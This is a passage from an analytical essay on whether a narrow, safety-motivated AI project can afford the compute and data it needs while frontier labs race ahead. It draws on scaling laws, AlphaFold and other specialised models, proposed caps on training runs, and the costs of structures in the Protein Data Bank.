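A lab can also change its share quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the method is disputed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. This equals about 100 years of work by a single agent.

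At $50 billion a year, all of OpenAI's compute for 88 hours costs about $500 million, and the agents probably used a small part of it. A specialist group that had led the field for years could have fallen far behind by the end of the week.

The lab may not be able to move all of its chips to research. Some of the chips that serve its customers belong to cloud companies that sell access to its models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control this capacity. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a short, concentrated effort because a computer can check each proof. Ten thousand agents could propose many antiviral drugs in 88 hours, but testing them in cells and animals would still take months.

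A narrow project is therefore least exposed to a sudden effort of this kind when its progress depends on slow measurements, and most exposed when a computer can score its work. Finding software flaws, like mathematics, is closer to the second case.

### Rising spending and falling costs

Two trends affect the gap over time. Rivals spend more each year, and a given level of ability gets cheaper. Suppose that a rival now spends S a year on the task, and that its spending grows by a factor g each year. Suppose also that a fixed ability now costs K, and that its cost falls by a factor e each year. After t years

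rival's annual spending = S × g^t

cost of the fixed ability = K ÷ e^t

The companies' recent growth suggests a g of 3 to 4, if the task's share of their spending stays the same. For e, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses earlier estimates that each year better algorithms make an operation 2.8 times as effective and better hardware provides 1.4 times as many operations per dollar. Multiplying these gives an e of about 3.9.

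Now suppose a project has a constant budget of $300 million a year. The rival starts by spending $600 million a year on the task, with g equal to 3. The ability the project needs would cost $3 billion to create today.

| Years from now | Rival's spending on the task that year | Cost of the fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 million | $3 billion |
| 1 | $1.8 billion | $765 million |
| 2 | $5.4 billion | $195 million |
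| 3 | $16.2 billion | $50 million |

If the requirement is fixed, the project can't afford the system today but can pay for it from a single year's budget in two years. If the requirement is relative, the project spends half as much as its rival today and one-eighteenth as much in two years. The falling cost doesn't help in that case because the rival benefits from it too. The project would have to triple its budget every year to keep spending half as much as the rival.

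A team with a fixed requirement and a distant deadline may therefore do better to spend its first years on data, tests and small experiments, and buy the large training run when it is cheaper. The rival will meet the requirement first, which may be welcome. But if the founder doesn't trust the rival with the result, the team's requirement depends on the rival's progress and isn't fixed.

The project shouldn't count on e being 3.9. That figure comes from language models, and costs may fall more slowly in a field where few people are looking for better methods. It also covers only compute, and the price of testing a drug in animals, for example, does not fall by three-quarters a year. Chip rental also became more expensive in 2026. If rental prices rose by 30 percent a year while algorithms improved by 2.8 times, e would be about 2.2, and the cost of a $3 billion ability would take three years,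 instead of about 1.7, to fall to the project's budget of $300 million.

The value of g also cannot stay at 3 or 4 for long. If the rival spends a constant share of its compute budget on the task, the last row of the table implies that the whole budget grows 27-fold. OpenAI would then be spending $1.35 trillion a year on compute. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that global spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

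So far Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its output. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the two companies hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its investment in chips and data centres every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

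Lenders could slow the labs sooner, though they haven't yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt to fund Anthropic's planned US data centres. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue jumped.

A slowdown would leave the labs with an enormous lead in compute. For a project whose compute needs depend on how much the labs have, the only benefit would be that the lead grew more slowly. A donor who doubled the project's budget each year might then keep it from falling further behind.

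### Diminishing returns and AI that speeds up research

A growing gap in spending matters less if each increase in compute improves models less than the last. Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argue that "meek" models, trained on a small, constant budget, will eventually perform nearly as well as the best models, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially.

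They compare a leader, whose spending grows by a factor g each year, with a developer who spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better algorithms and hardware, the factor e above. If both begin with compute C, the difference in their error after t years is

gap = A(e^t C)^−α − A((g e)^t C)^−α

Here A is a constant and α is the exponent of the scaling law, which Gundlach and colleagues set at 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster. The gap therefore starts at zero, widens at first, and then narrows once the leader has little error left to remove.

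They set g at 3.57 and start both developers at $1,000. Under the formula, the gap is widest a little over three years after the start, at about 0.20 on the standard scale for a language model's prediction error. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the other developer. With an older scaling law, which has a smaller exponent, the gap would widen for about ten years before starting to close.

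That result is encouraging for small projects, but prediction error is only an indirect measure of usefulness, and the evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models within a fixed price range had moved much closer to the best ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they instead compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubt that their argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Such models can learn things that no human text contains, and both methods are now central to frontier training.

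A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, showed that whether a small developer catches up with the leader depends on how ability is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does at 100 percent, the small developer always catches up eventually. The leader may stay ahead permanently on a measure with no limit. Under fairly mild conditions, the gap on such a measure closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

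A model's advantage can depend on how it is measured. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI. One gives it tasks of a few hours and wants fewer mistakes. Since no model can do better than 100 percent, this engineer will care less and less about the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the AI to complete ever longer tasks without help, and will keep benefiting from the more expensive model. Chess is a real example of the first case. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, so someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a supercomputer.

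A system that must design a drug against known viruses, or detect a known class of software flaw 99 percent of the time, has a fixed rather than a relative requirement. The final improvements can still take a lot of compute. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. If the compute available on a constant budget grows 3.9-fold a year (e = 3.9), a project gains that much in a little over three years.

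A contest with attackers is different because the reward can go to whoever ranks first. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in such contests the developer with more compute can keep winning even as the difference in ability shrinks towards zero. Their mathematics does not determine how large the reward for a tiny lead will be. In software security it might be large, because a single flaw that the defender misses can be enough for an attack to succeed.

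*Meek Models* also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in algorithms. That was a reasonable simplification when labs published most of their ideas. It is less reasonable if labs use their own AI to find improvements and keep them secret.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, concludes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

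Research may not have sped up as much as spending on agents has grown, because researchers could be using agents wastefully and experiments still need chips. A narrow project can also pay to use the same agents as long as labs sell access, but a lab can use its own agents at cost and before anyone else.

Suppose that secret improvements double the value of a lab's compute each year, on top of the improvements available to everyone. If g is 3, the lab's effective lead then grows sixfold a year instead of threefold. For a project racing the lab, the gap grows 36-fold in two years.

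In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same doubling raises the widest gap in prediction error from about 0.20 to about 0.27, and the gap after ten years only from 0.09 to 0.10. The effect is this small because the gap can never be larger than the small developer's own remaining error, which keeps falling as shared methods improve.

Slower improvement in shared methods would hurt the small developer more. If the leader progresses as before but half of the annual gain from algorithms stays secret, the small developer's algorithms improve by 1.4 times a year instead of 2.8. The gap after ten years is then about 0.29, more than three times as large. A project with a fixed requirement should therefore worry more about labs that stop publishing than about labs that move faster. It can still reach its goal if they publish late, but the cost of its system will fall much more slowly if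 they publish nothing.

### Caps on general AI

Governments could also narrow the gap by law, for example through Aguirre's proposed limits on training and running AI. In a more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's Technical Governance Team call for the United States and China to lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI much smarter than people.

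The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on AI algorithms. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what once took about 240 times as many, and a limit on compute alone would soon become ineffective. Gundlach and colleagues likewise concluded that limits on compute might not keep advanced abilities from spreading.

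The proposal's research restrictions are meant to stop more capable general models while allowing safe and useful narrow ones. The proposal also calls for explicit exemptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars.

A legal limit of 10^24 operations per training run would almost eliminate the funding gap between a narrow project and a frontier lab for final runs. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and utilisation, a run of that size costs between about $1.2 million and $5.6 million. A nonprofit with C$300 million could afford many such runs, and OpenAI could not legally do a larger one even with its $50 billion. A rich lab could still pay for thousands of runs at the limit and pick the best, but the rules on research would restrict what it could try.

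The agreement would help a project with a relative requirement mainly by stopping its rivals' general models from improving. Attackers could still use the best models from before the agreement, so defending software against them would remain hard.

A project with a fixed requirement might lose from the agreement, because it was counting on cheaper training and the agreement is meant to stop much of the research that makes training cheaper. In the earlier example, the cost of the $3 billion ability fell by a factor of 3.9 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 2.8 and hardware 1.4. If the research stopped and only hardware improved, the project would wait nearly seven years for the cost to fall to $300 million, instead of about 1.7. A system at that price would also need far more than 10^24 operations, so the project could build it only if its exemption covered the size of the training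 run as well as the research.

Monitoring would also cause problems. Inspectors would check that training runs between the two thresholds used only approved methods, perhaps from a list. A team that had found a new and safer way to train a narrow system would have to persuade the inspectors that the method wouldn't help build a general one.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest reaching it in stages. A project that starts now has to plan for its absence. If the agreement were reached, the frontier labs might turn to exempt narrow applications, as Aguirre expects under the caps he proposes. The gap in general AI could then stay fixed while the gap on the project's own task grew.

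## How much compute one task needs

Researchers usually predict the result of a training run with a scaling law, but the best-known laws describe how well a model predicts ordinary text, not how well it performs a particular task. The compute used to build specialised systems is better evidence of how much a single task needs.

### What a compute deficit does to error

The usual law for language models has the form given earlier:

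L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues proposed this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) for models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so D is measured in tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from training it on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two extra errors are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

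Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so the compute is

C ≈ 6ND

A developer with a fixed C has to trade a larger model against more training data. The best choice is the one at which a 1 percent increase in N would reduce the error as much as a 1 percent increase in D. If the developer always makes that choice, the error above the floor E is proportional to

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

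Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these values, the error above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.178. The table shows the results for a run of 10^24 operations and for developers with a tenth and a thousandth of that compute.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Error above the floor | Total error |
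|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.14 | 1.96 |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 570 billion | 0.21 | 2.03 |
| 10^21 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 0.49 | 2.31 |

A tenfold deficit multiplies the error above the floor by 1.5, and a thousandfold deficit multiplies it by 3.4. The total error rises by only 4 percent and 18 percent, because the floor makes up most of it. The last column can also be read as the probability that each model typically gives to the correct next token, which is about 14 percent for the first model, 13 percent for the second and 10 percent for the third.

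Other estimates imply that the deficit has a smaller effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives an exponent of 0.093 for a modern model design. With that exponent, the two deficits multiply the error above the floor by about 1.2 and 1.9.

### How the law has changed

The first widely used scaling law came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that error fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew, over more than six orders of magnitude. Their formula set no minimum error, and its exponent for compute was only 0.050. They advised developers to put most new compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

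Many developers took this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

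Much of the disagreement came from method. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference in exponents largely to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of their count. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and found that the published constants fitted them badly, because the program that estimated the constants had stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues also claimed a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs, when they had probably done fewer than 500.

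The main advice held up when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the model sizes in the data in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. Under most distortions of reasonable size, the best ratio was still about 20 tokens per parameter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) confirms that leaving out the floor makes the exponents look far too small. It also recommends replacing the formula with a more flexible fit, so the constants above are best treated as approximations.

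These revisions slightly improve the outlook for small developers. A thousandfold compute deficit raises total error by 41 percent under the 2020 law, compared with 18 percent in the table.

### Why the law does not give the price of a task

The scaling law averages error over all the training data. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns protein chemistry. If the model's error on those tokens doubled, the average would rise by only about 0.0002. A chemist would find the model much worse, but the change would be too small to notice on the scaling curve.

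The constants are also specific to one kind of data. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of theirs depended on how they split text into tokens and had no fundamental meaning. The same formula can fit data from other fields with different constants. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits it to data on individual cells, where D is the number of cells instead of tokens. Across 22 combinations of model size and data, the formula's predictions were mostly within 2 percent of the measured error.

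A narrow project could do the same in its own field, but it would need a second curve. The first curve, from a series of small training runs, would show how error falls with compute. The second would show how often the system's answers work at each level of error. The team could then choose a success rate, use the second curve to find the error it requires, and use the first to find the compute needed. In drug design, the second curve could cost more than the first because every point on it needs laboratory tests.

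### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best-documented case of a narrow system that reached its goal. According to Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, DeepMind developed it soon after its Go program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the project had a rich owner from the start. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its competitors at CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem.

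*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) reports that training took about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, followed by another four days of fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein. The team first trained a model to predict structures for about 356,000 proteins, then trained the final model on a mixture of these predictions and structures measured in laboratories. They trained five versions to get more varied predictions.

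AlphaFold took very little compute to train for such an important system. *FastFold* (2022) puts one full training run at 33,792 TPU-hours. The paper's more efficient version needed 20,738 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which would cost about $47,000 at the $2.25 an hour used earlier. If the chips ran throughout at the speed FastFold reached during fine-tuning, they performed about 9 × 10^20 operations. Training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took more than 4,000 times as many.

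The text formula, 6ND, would have underestimated the compute AlphaFold needed by a factor of hundreds. AlphaFold has only 97 million parameters, and its main training stage used about 10 million samples of up to 256 amino acids each. If each amino acid counts as a token, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. This is too low because AlphaFold compares every pair of positions in a protein, so it uses each parameter many times per amino acid.

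The final runs were probably a small part of the total cost. Six full runs, one for the first model and five for the final versions, would cost about $280,000 at FastFold's efficiency. The 2021 paper has 34 authors. If 20 people worked on the project full time for four years, at $400,000 a year each including overheads, staff would cost $32 million, more than 100 times as much as the six runs. That excludes any spending on failed experiments.

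Much of that work went into the design. The team built knowledge of geometry and physics into the network, which helped it learn from a limited number of measured structures. Some of this turned out to be unnecessary. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024) reports that removing most of the complexity from the part that produced the final structure only modestly affected accuracy. The next version used a simpler, more general method for that part. Sutton would have predicted this change, but the expert design had already produced a system that biologists could use.

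### Copying AlphaFold

A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, according to Epoch AI. The team's paper, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021), describes how they tried many designs before DeepMind had published its method. They knew roughly what DeepMind had done and that it worked, so they didn't have to spend years on a problem that might have had no solution.

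A later project, OpenFold, reproduced the training itself and published the code. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) reports a run on only 44 A100 chips. On 90 test cases from the next CASP contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. But training the full model from scratch was too expensive, so the team used DeepMind's released model to generate 270,000 of the structures they trained on. They also had three more years of measured structures than DeepMind did. OpenFold is therefore good evidence that a university can copy a finished system cheaply, but weaker evidence that it could have built the first one.

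Training has also become much faster. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024) cut the initial training stage from seven days to 10 hours. It used 2,080 Nvidia H100 chips, or 20,800 chip-hours, so it saved time but not much money. For a team that needs to try many designs, the time may matter more than the money.

AlphaFold was cheap to train, but Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that it brought Google prestige and little direct revenue. A safety-motivated project could probably have afforded AlphaFold's final training run, but it would also have needed an owner willing to pay for the years of work before it.

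### Other specialised systems

Specialised systems need very different amounts of compute, even within biology. RETFound-Green, which analyses photographs of the retina, is at the low end. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2025) reports that the developers trained it in eight hours on a desktop computer with a gaming chip. *Emyx* (2026) gives training times for two protein-design systems, Emyx itself and the earlier RFdiffusion3.

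Evo 2, a model of DNA from all domains of life, is at the other end. Nvidia says that Evo 2's developers trained the largest version on 2,048 H100 chips and that the data contained 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so 6ND gives about 2 × 10^24 operations.

| System | Use | Chip-hours for one training run | Cost at $2.25 an hour |
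|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound-Green | Analysing retinal photographs | 6.5 | $15 |
| Emyx | Designing proteins | 682 | $1,500 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Designing proteins | 2,688 | $6,000 |
| AlphaFold 2, FastFold version | Predicting protein structures | 20,738 | $47,000 |
| Evo 2 | Modelling genomes | 2.4 million | $5.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General reasoning | 4.5 million | $10 million |
| OpenAI's o1 | General reasoning | 45 million | $100 million |

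The last three rows are estimates for H100 chips at 25 percent utilisation. The o1 estimate is based on Epoch AI's guess of 4 × 10^25 operations, which Epoch calls speculative. Both general models are nearly two years old, and the labs' newest models have probably used more compute. The chips in the other rows differ in speed and price, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

Evo 2 took more than 300,000 times as much compute to train as RETFound-Green, and about half as much as DeepSeek-R1. Knowing that a system is narrow therefore tells a founder very little about how much compute it needs. How much the system must cover within its subject is a better guide. Evo 2 handles only DNA, but its developers wanted it to cover every kind of organism and many possible uses. Protein models show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's data on biology models, the largest models that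 learn from protein sequences in general use about ten times as much training compute as the largest that predict one property, such as structure.

### Whether more compute still helps

Villalobos and Atanasov reported for Epoch AI in 2025 that developers of biology models increased their training compute quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that. Since 2021, training compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year among the largest models of protein and DNA sequences and about 2.2-fold among the largest models for specific properties, although the second figure could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 7.4. Growth may have slowed because larger models were no longer worth the money, or because universities and small companies ran out of money.

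Developers of the large models say that scaling up still improves them. On the Latent Space podcast, the team behind ESM, a family of protein models, said that its abilities improve predictably with training compute, and that ESMFold2, their newest structure predictor, does better when it uses more compute on each problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Ali Madani of the protein-design company Profluent instead attributes the gains mostly to more training data. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, but the results for individual cells also suggest that scale helps.

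More compute can also make a model worse when relevant data are scarce. During the development of AlphaFold 3, some of the model's abilities peaked early and then declined, while others still needed more training. The model had most likely started to memorise the few examples relevant to the declining abilities. A larger compute budget would not have solved this, so the team had to change how often each type of example appeared in training and stop training at a point that balanced the different abilities.

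Compute can still help after training. AlphaFold 3's predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets kept improving as the team generated more attempts and picked the best, even at 1,000 attempts per target. Predictions for most other kinds of molecule did not improve as much. A project that designs antibodies may therefore need much more compute to run its model than one that predicts the shapes of single proteins.

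A better method can greatly reduce the compute a task needs. Emyx needed a quarter of RFdiffusion3's chip-hours, although the main parts of the two networks have the same dimensions. The original RETFound took 112 days of A100 time, about 400 times as much as RETFound-Green, whose developers saved most of that time by using a smaller model, fewer images and a new training objective. Under the scaling law for text, using 400 times less compute would almost triple the part of the error that more compute can reduce. But that law assumes both developers use the same method, and in a field where few people have worked on efficiency, a small team may be able to find a much better one.

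### Specialised and general training at the same cost

The claim that narrow training takes less compute needs a direct test. A good test would give two teams equal compute, have one train only on the task and the other on a broad mixture, and compare their results on the task. Most available comparisons also change something else.

The closest evidence comes from smaller models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares their scores on MATH and AIME, which contain competition problems, and on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. A model's active parameters are those it uses for each token, so their number is a rough measure of how much compute the model needs to run.

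| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Small version | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest version | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest version keeps 86 percent of the full model's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA. Random guessing would score 25 percent on GPQA, which has four options per question, so the smallest version knows very little of that material. Epoch AI estimates that the saving in pretraining compute is several-fold for GPQA and several orders of magnitude for MATH, plausibly because the science questions in GPQA require more stored knowledge, which takes parameters. The small models also fall behind on the harder AIME problems, so a second reason may be that they are worse at longer or more original reasoning.

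Anyone starting from nothing would save less than this, because the small models learned from a teacher model that cost about $10 million to train. Developers can also tune a model so closely to a test that it does worse on real work. The scores do support the claim that two tasks in neighbouring fields can need very different amounts of general ability, so a founder cannot infer how much compute it takes to design a drug from how much it takes to predict a protein's shape.

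### Tasks that are narrow only in name

The main objection to a cheap narrow project rests on that difference. Hubinger's examples are protein folding and nanotechnology. Protein folding has a clear input, a clear output and many known answers. Developing a new technology such as nanotechnology involves reading across several fields, inventing designs, planning experiments, writing software and working out why things failed. If one system has to do all of that, training it may cost nearly as much as training a general model.

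The usual reply is to split the task, give some parts to specialised systems and leave the rest to people. Drexler's services and Aguirre's tools for experts both work this way. Suppose a project wants a protein coating for ventilation filters that traps airborne flu viruses. It could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who does it | Chip-hours for training |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the protein has to do | People | None |
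| Propose proteins that grip the virus | Specialised model | 2,700 |
| Predict their shapes and discard the poor ones | Specialised model | 21,000 |
| Predict which ones survive heat and drying | Specialised model | 21,000 |
| Make and test the best candidates | People and laboratory robots | None |
| Work out why candidates failed | People | None |
| Plan manufacturing and safety trials | People | None |

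The first two models cost as much to train as RFdiffusion3 and AlphaFold 2, and the cost of the third is a guess. Together the final training runs cost about $100,000. If final runs account for a tenth of compute spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the project's total compute bill is about $1 million. A single system that could do every step except the laboratory work might need a final run like that of DeepSeek-R1 or o1, which would bring the total compute bill to between $100 million and $1 billion.

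Employing thirty specialists for three years, at $300,000 a year each, would add $27 million. The divided project would still be much cheaper than building a general system, as long as the split doesn't make it too slow.

If each round of making and testing proteins takes four weeks, and people need another two weeks to understand the results and choose what to try next, a project that needs 30 rounds to succeed will take about three and a half years. A system that could do the thinking in an hour would cut this to about two years and four months. If the deadline is four years and the requirement doesn't change, the slower project is good enough.

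The same division of work suits software security badly. A computer may test a possible flaw in a minute, but a person needs a day to work out why the test failed, so thirty rounds take a month. An attacker whose general model does each step in a minute finishes thirty rounds in an hour. When people do the thinking, it takes up a third of the protein project's time and nearly all of the security project's.

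The amount of human work also depends on how often the system meets something it can't handle. Hubinger described a way to manage this called narrow reward modelling. People judge the system's work, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use that model's scores to train the system. This requires less of the experts than demonstrating the task would, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Developers also train the system to stop when a situation is too different from its training.

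Each time the system stops, a person has to take over the work. If the filter project examines 10,000 candidates a round and the system stops on 1 percent of them, the specialists have to review 100 cases in their two weeks, or ten each working day. At 10 percent they would have 100 a day, and the team would have to hire more people, accept slower rounds or pay to train the system more broadly.

This assumes that somebody can write the list of steps. Specialists probably can for a protein coating, because people have designed similar things before. But nobody knows which smaller problems would add up to a working design for a machine that assembles materials atom by atom, and finding them may be most of the work. People can't do that part for the AI if they don't know how, which may be why MIRI expected to need general intelligence even for a short list of engineering tasks.

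Before raising any money, a founder can check for this problem by asking specialists to write out the steps and say which ones they could do themselves. The project needs a system that can handle any steps they leave out or can't do, and the compute used for protein models doesn't indicate how much that system would need.

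## Whether data exist for the task

If nobody has recorded enough examples of a task, a team can pay to collect them, or train a system on other data and hope the ability carries over. Data can cost far more than compute, so this choice may matter more to a narrow project than the price of chips.

### Learning each task or generalising from others

Richard Ngo distinguished task-based from generalisation-based approaches to training AI in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In the task-based approach, developers train a system on the task itself, as they did for Go. In the generalisation-based approach, they train it on something else, and it then learns the new task with little or no practice. Ngo's example of generalisation was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that learned to predict text and could then do many other language tasks.

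Ngo thought some jobs, such as running a large company, would need the second approach. There are too few cases to learn from. If 500 companies each changed their chief executive every seven years, there would be about 3,600 examples in fifty years. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 140 million games of Go, roughly 40,000 times as many. Each case also depends on a lot of context. A decision to close a factory may depend on a promise made to a union two years earlier, a rival's plans and next year's interest rates. A simulator can't make up for the shortage, because it would have to include employees, customers and competitors who react to what the executive does, and simulating them well would already require something close to general AI.

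In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo explained that a system for a narrow field can memorise rules of thumb, but that a system has to learn more from less data if data are scarce, situations vary widely or the work takes a long time.

Much of this has held up. Models trained broadly on text now write software and prove theorems. Ngo also told Filan that neural networks, reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning (training without human labels, as when a model predicts the next word) would last, and frontier labs still rely on all three.

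The two approaches are less separate than Ngo's distinction suggests. Labs now take a broadly trained model and train it further on large numbers of specific tasks, which they would have little reason to do if generalisation were enough. The task-based approach also had one of its greatest successes, AlphaFold 2, in a field with plenty of data, months after Ngo's report. The company example is hard both to judge and to train for because it takes years to see whether an executive did well, and luck plays a large part.

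### Where the data can come from

The easiest tasks are those for which somebody has already taken the measurements. Protein structure is the most famous example, and electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, are another. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained more than 120 models, mostly on 2.3 million recordings from 1.6 million patients. Experts had labelled these recordings for six heart conditions, but some of the models were trained without the labels, for example by filling in missing heartbeats. These models generally did better on medical tasks they had not been trained on. A project may therefore get a lot from measurements that no expert has labelled.

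If a program can check answers, an AI system can generate its own training data. A thousand processors that each test one possible software flaw a minute can check 1.44 million attempts a day. The same method works in mathematics when a computer can check the proofs. The team still needs a supply of problems worth attempting, and the system has to solve some of them, because it learns little if every attempt fails.

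Simulation and self-play (in which a system practises against copies of itself) can produce even more data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) gives the figure for AlphaZero's games and reports that OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played more than 10,000 years of game time. Go is unusual because its rules describe the game completely. A simulator of a cell or a street leaves things out, so a system trained in it may learn behaviour that fails in the real one.

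Other tasks need new laboratory work or paid experts. Suppose the invented antiviral project chose H5N1 bird flu. Berman and Burley report in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that the public archive of protein structures holds more than 4,600 related to the virus that causes COVID-19 but only a little over 250 related to H5N1. At a common rough estimate of $100,000 per structure, matching that number for H5N1 would cost about $435 million, more than the project's annual budget. The real cost would probably be lower, since biologists can use one structure to help work out the next. The project may also need only a few hundred more structures, chosen where its model does worst, which would cost tens of millions of dollars.

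Expert work can be cheaper. If a specialist charges $150 an hour and takes ten hours to write a problem and a way to score the answers, 10,000 problems cost $15 million.

Finally, some tasks have almost no data, however much a project can spend. For example, a safety project might want a system to manage the response to a new pandemic. The world has had only about half a dozen influenza and coronavirus pandemics since 1900, and it would be unethical to start another to collect data. A team could train separate systems to forecast hospital admissions or design vaccines, but people or a general model would have to make the overall judgements.

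### The Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven structures. In its early years, staff mailed copies of the archive on magnetic tape to anyone who wanted one. In 1977 they sent out 14 tapes, each containing all 77 structures.

At first, scientists chose whether to contribute. By the 1980s it was clear that valuable data would be lost without firmer rules, so the biologist Fred Richards and colleagues petitioned to make depositing data a condition of publication. A committee of structural biologists issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually adopted the requirement. Many government and charitable funders now require it too.

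The Protein Data Bank reached 10,000 structures in 1999 and 100,000 in 2014. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* puts the total at more than 260,000 in 2026. *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* (Biester, Zardecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60,000 scientists have contributed. Each week, 400 to 500 new structures appear. Staff check every structure against common standards, and anyone may use the data without charge or restriction. US government agencies have helped fund the archive from the start, and European and Japanese public bodies and the Wellcome Trust now also support it.

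Berman and Burley roughly estimate that replacing the 214,070 structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) in 2023 would cost about $21 billion. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, from the archive's American data centre, gives a similar total, assuming an average of $100,000 per structure, and a later RCSB PDB leaflet puts it at more than $23 billion. An earlier paper, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*, put the cost of redetermining nearly 90,000 structures at between $1 billion and $10 billion, using a figure of about $70,000 each.

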